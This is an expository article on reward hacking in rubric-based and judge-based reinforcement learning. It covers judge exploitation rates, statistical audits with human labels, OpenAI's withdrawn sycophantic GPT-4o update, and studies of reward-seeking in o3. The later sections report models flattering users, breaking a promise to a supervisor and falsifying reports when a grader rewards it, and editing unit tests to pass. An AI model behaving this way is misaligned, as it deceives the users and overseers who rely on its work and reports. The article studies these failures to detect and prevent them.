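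Gunjal and colleagues therefore had language models write the rubrics, usually from a reference answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on another 1,000 prompts from the set.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
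| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubrics, from reference answers | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |

AI-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' when the model writing them had a reference answer. An expert can therefore write one good answer and let a model write the criteria. A single generic rubric for all prompts worked poorly.

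The HealthBench test favors rubrics because it scores responses with rubrics and because Gunjal and colleagues used the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, to train and evaluate the policies. Rubrics improved on plain ratings by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, but by at most 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that needs no judge.

Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalize faulty steps in a mathematical solution even when the final answer is right.

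### A weak judge and a strong one

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI reported a test of how much the judge's quality matters. Their four main training runs compared a weak judge with a strong one in medicine and in science. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and only the judge differed between the two runs in each subject. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that costs much more to run.

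A reference panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the policy's responses but was not used in training. The panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, so any difference in scores came from the judging.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected:

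$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N J}{\sum w\,N}$$

*N* is 1 for a newly credited criterion, and *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If a policy gains credit for criteria with weights 5, 4 and 1, and the whole panel rejects only the one with weight 4, the rate is 4/10, or 40%.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
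| Agreement with the panel's majority, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-judge run in medicine, about two-thirds of what the policy newly got credit for was wrong. This share rose similarly for policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters.

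Some of the wrong credits are probably noise. A judge with slightly random verdicts will sometimes pass a criterion it failed before, even if the response is no better. As real improvement slows, such switches make up a larger share of the new credits. But noise can't explain why the weak judge's reward kept climbing after the panel's leveled off.

HealthBench scores, graded by another model, also differed. Training with the weak judge raised the policy's score from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, but the score slipped to 27.7% by step 450, still above where it started. Training with the strong judge raised it to 31.9%, and it stayed close to that.

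The panel is also made of AI models. On about 3,200 verdicts by human experts in each subject, its members scored 79 to 81 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and failures equal weight. The strong judge scored 80 in both subjects, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. This gap of only four to six points in accuracy led to a large difference when models were optimized against the judges.

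### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the judge had been wrong in each of 53,447 cases, then sorted the descriptions:

- **Partial credit, 36.0%.** The criterion asks for several things, and the judge passes a response that does only some of them.
- **Reading between the lines, 34.6%.** The judge credits a statement that the response implies but never makes.
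- **Loose matching, 29.4%.** The judge accepts a related idea, or anything on the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, but in nearly the same proportions. The judges were already instructed to pass a criterion only if the response met every part of it, so stricter wording may not help much. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones probably would, because a judge could no longer give full credit to a response that met only part of a compound criterion.

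### A stopping signal without another judge

Grading every checkpoint with three expensive models isn't always practical. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs only the policy and the rubrics, called the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, have it write 10 responses to each of 300 prompts, and compute how probable each response is with and without the rubric:

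$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right]$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained policy 0.75 when it had the rubric. Without the rubric, the policy scored 0.25 before training and at most about 0.38 after.

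In each of the four main runs, the gap had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's reward, and the gap peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. The weak judges' own rewards were still rising at the end of training.

Stopping at the right time didn't gain much in these runs, though. With the weak medical judge, stopping when the training reward peaked lowered panel reward by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the size of the policy. Stopping when the gap peaked lowered it by at most 0.13. The measure also can't detect a bad rubric, because it only tracks how closely the policy follows the given rubric.

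### High marks for worse answers

A more accurate judge didn't solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without them, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. The table shows the panel's average ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

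| Quality | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics left out many of the ways a response can go wrong, which are much harder to list than what a good answer should include. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to being correct or leaving something out. Responses nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and made more false claims.

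HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 on HealthBench's prompts, which fits this explanation, although the prompts differ in other ways.

The judges without rubrics were told to rate conciseness and to pay special attention to false claims, both of which counted against long answers. Human raters might have been more forgiving, since raters in earlier projects often preferred longer responses, but none took part in this comparison. Each setting also had only one training run. The drop in factual correctness is the most worrying result, because it matters in medicine whatever length readers prefer.

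A better judge helps. Across the training runs, the strong judge cut the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Reducing the remaining decline probably requires changing the rubrics.

### Planting a known bias

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to determine when a policy started to exploit one. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues planted the biases themselves. They trained a policy with 4 billion parameters and added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had a chosen feature: certain words, a certain tone, praise of itself or a fixed layout. They tracked the reward without the bonus separately.

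The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, which covered four biases on two sets of tasks. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. In both sets of tasks, it began sooner when the rewarded feature had tended to appear in good responses early in training. Self-praise took longest to emerge but did the most damage. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

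Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches the training logs for the start of exploitation. It compares early and late outputs, guesses what the shortcut is and measures how common it has become. Its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which looked at each step in isolation, missed three of the six cases. Detection would probably be harder in real runs, because several biases can be present at once.

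### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can exploit a fixed rubric partly because the same criteria earn credit at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria each time the policy trains on a prompt. It scores all the responses to that prompt with the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable.

On average this leaves the direction of training unchanged, but it adds noise. If a response beats the average by *w*ₖδₖ on criterion *k*, and each criterion has a chance *f* of being dropped, the variance of its total lead is

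$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose one response leads by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of ten. If half the criteria are dropped at random, both lead by 5 points on average, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first and 1.6 for the second. The policy therefore gets a less reliable reward for a trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion than for a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as a proven explanation.

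They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters using GPT-4o-mini as the reward judge, and scored them every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. The table shows gold scores for the largest model. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Training | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
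| About 30% dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a much better policy than continuing with dropout. The two-point gain in medicine could also be luck, since two runs of a smaller model with identical settings differed by 3.1 points. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing.

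Dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse medical results than using the full rubric. Dropping near-duplicate criteria together worked better than dropping them separately in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. When two criteria cover the same thing and each is dropped separately with a 50% chance, at least one remains 75% of the time.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

A team can test a judge for flaws before training, but the judge's worst flaw isn't necessarily the one the policy will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, published in November, predict the first exploit by multiplying two numbers:

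$$\text{exposure} = (\text{how often the policy writes a pattern}) \times (\text{how often the judge wrongly accepts it})$$

Suppose a judge accepts pattern A 90% of the time and pattern B 30% of the time, but the policy writes A in only 1 of every 1,000 responses and B in 40. With 256 responses per step, the policy gets about 0.2 undeserved rewards per step from A and about 3 from B, so it should exploit B first.

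Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, using judges that compared its answers with a reference. They studied 14 known response patterns that contain no real work but that some judges accept. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of 36 runs with seven judges. The first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only 6. Blocking that first pattern delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps before another took over.

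Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO reinforces each rewarded response more strongly when few responses earn a reward, about 2.6 times as strongly on these problems as on easy ones.

The policy almost never produced these patterns on its own, so the researchers first trained it on examples of them. Without those examples, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. The method also covers only flaws someone has already listed, and the researchers did not test it on rubrics.

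### Choosing a judge, the criteria and a stopping point

**The judge.** Suppose the invented team uses 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens to grade each response. At the prices Yang and colleagues list, grading 2 million responses would cost $1,800 with GPT-4o-mini and $42,000 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, more than twice the team's budget for human labels. There are options in between. In tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller version of their strong judge, agreed with the panel on 90% of medical criteria and 91% of scientific ones. The team should compare several inexpensive judges before paying for a large one, focusing most on how often each gives credit wrongly.

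The rubric criteria need to put more weight on accuracy and on leaving out irrelevant material, but good penalties for faults are hard to write. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the AI-written criteria about faults, their policy's score didn't change. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates how a policy might exploit a rubric and repairs the rubric before training starts. The team can also leave some criteria out of the reward and use them only for testing. If the policy improves on the rewarded criteria but not on the test criteria, it is probably learning the rubric instead of the task. The test criteria should include faults that the rewarded ones don't mention.

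A judge that is too expensive for training can still score checkpoints to help decide when to stop. Grading 300 responses at each of 20 checkpoints with Claude Sonnet 4.6 would cost about $126. The team should also have a judge compare each checkpoint with the starting policy without seeing the rubric, because a stronger judge with the same rubric will miss the same faults. The team can then apply the *EvalStop* rule to both scores and stop training after several drops in a row.

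## Checking an AI judge with a small set of human labels

Suppose an AI judge grades all 2 million of a team's outputs and passes 70% of them, while people can check only a few hundred. The sampling error in the 70% figure is under 0.1 percentage points, but the judge's mistakes could still put it 20 points away from the share that people would pass. If people grade a few hundred of the same outputs, the team can estimate this gap and correct for it.

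### Correcting for known error rates

A judge's true-positive rate *t* is the share of good outputs that it passes, and its false-positive rate *f* is the share of bad outputs that it passes. If θ is the true share of good outputs, the judge's pass rate *p* is

$$p = t\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \theta = \frac{p - f}{t - f}$$

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a judge with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3. If that judge passes 70% of outputs, the true share of good outputs is (0.7 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 67%. The raw figure is close here, but if only 20% of outputs were good, the same judge would pass 42%.

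Now suppose the policy learns to write bad answers that the judge accepts, as policies trained against weak rubric judges did, and the false-positive rate rises to 0.5. The same 70% pass rate then means that only 50% of outputs are good, since (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5. A team that still used the error rates it measured before training would report 67%.

The formula remains valid when the share of good outputs changes, as long as *t* and *f* stay the same. They can change even when nobody has trained a model against the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95%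 interval that excluded zero.

The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with *t* − *f* at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The formula divides by this difference, so a small mistake in error rates borrowed from another model can cause a large mistake in the result. The judge's error rates can also differ between two checkpoints of the same policy, so each checkpoint needs its own human labels.

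### Correcting by the average difference

Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced under that name in 2023, doesn't require separate error rates. It takes the judge's average over all *N* outputs and adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts on the *n* labeled ones:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \hat s_j)$$

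Here *s* is 1 if people pass an output, and *ŝ* is 1 if the judge does. Suppose the judge passes 70% of all outputs and 72% of the labeled ones, while people pass 51% of the labeled ones. The judge's pass rate on the labeled outputs is 21 points higher than people's, so the estimated human pass rate on all outputs is 70 − 21, or 49%.

When the judge is poor, the full correction can add more noise than it removes. A tuned version starts from the human average and adjusts it only partly:

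$$\hat\theta = \bar s_{\text{labeled}} + \lambda\left(\bar{\hat s}_{\text{all}} - \bar{\hat s}_{\text{labeled}}\right)$$

The labeled sample in the example contains slightly too many outputs that the judge passes, so its human pass rate is probably a little too high. With the post-training error rates, the best λ is about 0.48, and the estimate is 51 − 0.48 × 2, or about 50%.

If judged outputs are plentiful, tuning multiplies the variance of the human average by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. The human labels are then worth

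$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels used alone. With a correlation of 0.7, that is *n*/0.51, so 500 labels do the work of about 980. The invented judge has a correlation of only 0.62 before training and 0.44 after, which makes 500 labels worth about 810 and 620. The table gives the 95% margins of error, in percentage points, that 500 random labels leave.

| Method | Before training (true share 67%) | After training (true share 50%) |
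|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.1 | ±4.4 |
| Error-rate correction | ±5.3 | ±9.0 |
| Prediction-powered, full correction | ±3.6 | ±4.5 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | ±3.3 | ±3.9 |

As the policy exploits the judge, the judge's verdicts also become less useful for the audit. Correcting for error rates is worse here than ignoring the judge, because the team must estimate both rates and divide by their difference. Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formulas imply that a judge with equal accuracy on good and bad outputs must be right more than 85% of the time before this correction can beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons met their condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close.

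Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the untuned prediction-powered estimate has a smaller variance than error-rate correction for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. They also tested error-rate correction and the tuned prediction-powered method on real votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 41 to 49 human labels per pair. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with error-rate correction and 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned method. By the usual formula, the human labels alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so using these judges saved few labels, if any.

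Both corrections fail if the labels are out of date. Before training, people passed 3.3 points fewer outputs than the judge did. Subtracting that old difference from the judge's new pass rate of 70% gives 67% again, but the true rate is 50%.

### A limit of twice the labels

Better statistical methods can't compensate for a weak correlation between an AI judge's scores and human labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many outputs the judge scores.

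"No more accurate" means that the judge agrees with people no more often than the model is right. A judge that passed everything would reach that level, since it would agree with people on every good output. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the judge catches every failure but also rejects a ninth of the good outputs. The judge agrees with people 90% of the time, yet half its rejections are mistaken. Its squared correlation with human verdicts is 0.44, so each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the judge still catches every failure and half its rejections are still mistaken, this figure approaches 2 as failures become rarer, but never exceeds it.

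The theorem assumes pass-or-fail verdicts, randomly chosen labels, correct human verdicts and a judge that is at least 50% accurate. Reward modeling started from the assumption that checking an output is much easier than producing it, and when that is true, the theorem's condition fails. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on the saving rises to a factor of four. The invented judge fits this case before training, with 17% mistakes against the policy's 33%, but its actual saving is only a factor of 1.6.

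Dorner and colleagues found similarly modest savings in practice. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, AI judges more than halved the number of human labels needed only when the strongest judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge report a probability instead of a verdict increased the savings, to slightly more than half the labels for Llama 3 70B. Dividing outputs into groups and sampling from each can save a little more.

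Newer judges don't necessarily predict human preferences better. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched 68.34% of about 55,000 human choices between chatbot answers. If both sides win equally often and the judge is equally likely to be wrong whichever side wins, the correlation between its choices and the human ones is 0.37. Combining 500 human labels with the judge's choices then gives an estimate about as precise as 580 human labels alone would. Some of the mismatch comes from disagreement between people, which no judge can predict.

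High agreement doesn't guarantee a small bias. A judge that agrees with people on 95% of outputs can overstate or understate the pass rate by up to 5 percentage points. If it understates the better of two checkpoints and overstates the worse one, it can rank them in the wrong order even when their true pass rates are nearly 10 points apart.

### Valid tests, bounded errors and better samples

Sometimes a team only needs to decide whether a model meets a threshold, such as fewer than 25% bad outputs. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that limits the chance of approving a bad model to a chosen level, such as 5%, even though the judge makes mistakes.

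Before training, the invented judge rejects 70% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones. If 25% of outputs were bad, it would reject 0.7 × 25 + 0.1 × 75, or 25%. Because the team estimated those rates from 500 labels, the test needs a margin. For the policy to pass, the judge must reject fewer than about 22.5% of outputs, which corresponds to 20.8% being bad. With the same 500 human labels and no judge, the team could approve the policy if people rejected fewer than 21.8%, so this judge doesn't help. If the team knew the error rates exactly, it would need almost no margin. Feng and colleagues found that having to estimate the rates weakened all the practical methods they compared.

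Another approach accepts a little bias in exchange for less noise. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) fits the failure rate and the judge's error rates together to all the data, while keeping each error rate within a range calculated from the human labels. This stops a small sample from producing implausible error rates. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when the researchers also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few human labels. Dorner and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out such gains because it covers only unbiased estimates.

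A team can also choose more carefully which outputs people label. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) does this to estimate how well a judge's scores correlate with human ones. It draws 20 random subsets and measures how well the judge agrees with other AI judges on each. People then label the subset where that agreement is closest to its value on the full dataset. Across 15 datasets, this reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with a single random sample and cut the number of labels needed by 32.5%. The method works only if a subset that is typical of the judge's agreement with other AI judges is also typical of its agreement with people, which may not be true if a policy has found a flaw that all the judges share.

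The usual formulas also stop being valid when earlier answers determine which items to label next, because most of them assume a sampling scheme fixed in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes an extension for ranking models when evaluators choose each pair to compare as results come in. For estimating a single pass rate, a random sample is simpler and less likely to go wrong.

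### Biases that more verdicts cannot reveal

An audit also needs human labels because a judge's own comparisons can't show whether it prefers long answers or whether the long answers are better. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for a Bradley–Terry model with an added bias term:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + c\,(x_A - x_B)\big)$$

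Here *x* is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a plain one, and *c* is the judge's bias toward elaboration. If we add any amount to the quality *r* of every elaborate answer and subtract the same amount from *c*, all the probabilities stay the same.

Suppose the judge prefers an elaborate answer to a plain one 73% of the time, a difference of about 1 in log-odds. The elaborate answer could be better by 1 with no judge bias, equally good with a bias of 1 toward elaboration, or worse by 1 with a bias of 2. In 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help show which explanation was right. Software that reports a "debiased" score from such data relies on an assumption, usually that quality and elaboration are unrelated.

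Position bias can be isolated by swapping the order of the answers, which changes their positions but not their quality. Xu and colleagues isolate the effect of elaboration in a similar way, by showing the judge plain and elaborate versions of the same content. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborate version every time. The other approach is to use trusted labels to check whether a correction brings the judge's choices closer to people's. The length correction described earlier can work because it is fitted to human choices.

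A team that finds a bias may try telling the judge to ignore it. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested this with citations. Before the instructions were added, GPT-5.5 preferred the version with citations in 85.8% of pairs with identical content. Strict instructions removed this preference, but the judges then called ties between answers that human annotators could clearly tell apart. They still got at least 93% of the comparisons right when one answer was plainly wrong, so a test limited to obvious errors would have missed the damage. Removing the citations before judging preserved nearly all the finer distinctions. The team should measure the judge's errors again after any change to its instructions.

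### Running the audit

1. **Sample from the current policy.** At each checkpoint, the team draws 500 of the policy's new outputs at random. If it deliberately includes extra high-scoring outputs, it has to record each output's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.
2. **Label blind.** Raters shouldn't see the judge's verdict or know which checkpoint wrote an output, since either could influence them. Mixing in some outputs from the previous checkpoint helps to detect a change in the raters' standards. Having two people label some outputs shows how noisy the human verdicts are.
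3. **Re-estimate everything.** The team runs the judge on the same 500 outputs and calculates both error rates, the correlation and the tuned estimate, each with a margin of error. If *t* − *f* is close to zero, the judge can hardly tell good outputs from bad ones, and the team should stop using it as a reward.
4. **Compare checkpoints.** In the invented example, the difference between the two estimates has a margin of about 5 points, so the fall from 67% to 50% would be obvious. The rise in the false-positive rate from 30% to 50% would also stand out, with a margin of about 9 points. Detecting a change of 2 points in the true share would take about 3,300 labels per checkpoint.
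5. **Reserve part of the budget.** Six audits need 3,000 labels, or 15% of the team's 20,000 if a pass-or-fail label costs the same as a comparison. The team should set this money aside before training and save at least one audit for the final policy. It must not use a checkpoint's audit labels to train the reward model or revise the judge's instructions until that audit is finished, and it needs new labels to test the revised judge.

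## Signs that a trained model is serving its grader

A team that audits its judge can still release a bad model if nobody checks for the fault the model has. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, using automatic tests and trials with experts and real users. It released the update, then withdrew it within days because the model flattered people.

### A flattering update that passed its tests

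OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the updated model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2, 2025. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

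A new signal can do this without outweighing the old one. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while the votes favor the flattering answer by 0.6. If the votes get a share *w* of the total weight, the frank answer leads by 0.3(1 − *w*) − 0.6*w*. The table shows the best policy for a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to write either answer.

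| Weight on votes | Frank answer's lead | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 5% |
| 20% | 0.12 | 23% |
| 40% | −0.06 | 65% |

At 20%, the combined reward still ranks the frank answer first, so testing its accuracy on such pairs would reveal no problem, even though flattery has become almost five times as common.

A response that the policy has just written has no user votes yet, so training requires a way to predict them. OpenAI doesn't say how it did this, but a reward model is the obvious choice, which would make this a case of amortized human judgment. Labels weren't scarce, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. More votes would have reduced the noise in the labels but not the bias from users' preference for agreement, which paid raters share.

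The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers worried about the change in tone and style, and some felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI weighed those impressions against the good results and released the update.

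The trial with users was a poor check on this fault because it measured votes, side-by-side preferences and usage. Users who enjoy flattery would reward it both in training and in the trial. Ziegler and colleagues had the same problem in 2019, when they used one pool of raters for both training and testing.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

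OpenAI then committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In the first account, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is a better target but takes longer to measure and is harder to trace to any one response.

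OpenAI's explanation of the cause is an early assessment. Neither account describes a training run without the voting signal, so people outside the company can't tell how much of the flattery the signal caused.

### Teaching a model that its grader and its users disagree

GPT-4o could have become flattering without representing a grader at all, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely whatever process in the model produces them. A different problem arises if a model forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what developers want.

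Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They asked a late version for a random odd number, but left a stray block of data in the prompt describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Prompts like that make an unreliable test, because a capable model may recognize the setup and choose whatever it expects the evaluator to want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training:

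1. A language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and company memos, set in a world where the grader gives higher marks to one coding style. It writes as many in which users prefer the opposite style.
2. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses the first style.

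If *f* is the first style, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{users want } f)$$

where the other party always wants the opposite. If documents described only the grader's taste, a model might infer that users share it and follow it for their sake. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen in early trials, and setting the two parties against each other rules it out.

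The experiments used three style choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The documents covered the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Testing every pairing in both directions took 36 trained copies of each of four versions of o3.

The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, grew from the early version to the late one, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to anything they read. Of the four main sets of tasks, two showed a clear increase and two showed mixed results.

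The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the job. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the job and leaders who demand honesty, and the other set reversed the roles. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
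|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents. Its behavior changed greatly when it learned from documents that the grader rewards honesty, even though the leaders in those documents wanted the job finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

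To check the method, the researchers tried it on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the tests. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points for the model built on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For the model built on Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The method did less well with a model the researchers had trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They suspect this training had not fully worked.

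Reading the models' reasoning would have missed some of this behavior. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%.

The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways, though those changes would explain the trend only if they affected late versions more than early ones.

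The main limitation of these experiments for amortized human judgment is that none measured whether a policy trained against a reward model or an AI judge forms beliefs about that grader. The shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), counts reward models as graders, but the documents described an automatic code grader of the kind used with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result. Redwood's models also learned from unit tests.

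A policy that reasoned about its judge could probably exploit the judge sooner. The policy that Lyu and colleagues studied almost never wrote the empty responses that fooled its judges until they trained it on examples, but one that reasoned about its judge might produce such responses without examples.

### How training spreads a trait that nobody rewarded

A trait can become more common without earning any reward, provided it tends to occur in responses that do. Let *z* be 1 for responses with the trait and 0 for the rest, and let *w* be the factor by which training multiplies a response's probability. Since *w* averages 1 over the old policy's responses, the trait's share changes by

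$$\Delta \bar z = \mathbb{E}[wz] - \mathbb{E}[z] = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z)$$

This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and 30% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones sound confident. Then 20% of all its answers sound confident. If training on correctness alone raises the share of correct answers to 90%, the share that sound confident rises to 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 28%.

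*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a small simulated policy whose reward depended only on a hidden measure of quality. Traits became more common if they correlated positively with quality and less common if they correlated negatively. A trait that appeared in none of the responses could not become more or less common. The paper also applies the equation to small language models.

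Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the pressures during reinforcement learning that make a trait more or less common. Most discussion of how models acquire bad habits relies on qualitative arguments, and the researchers want a way to measure and test them. One prediction is that more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

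Suppose a training run has 10,000 updates, split evenly among the kinds of task. With 10 kinds, 1,000 updates can reinforce a trick that works on only one kind. With 1,000 kinds, only 10 updates can. In both cases, all 10,000 can reinforce working out what the grader checks and then supplying it.

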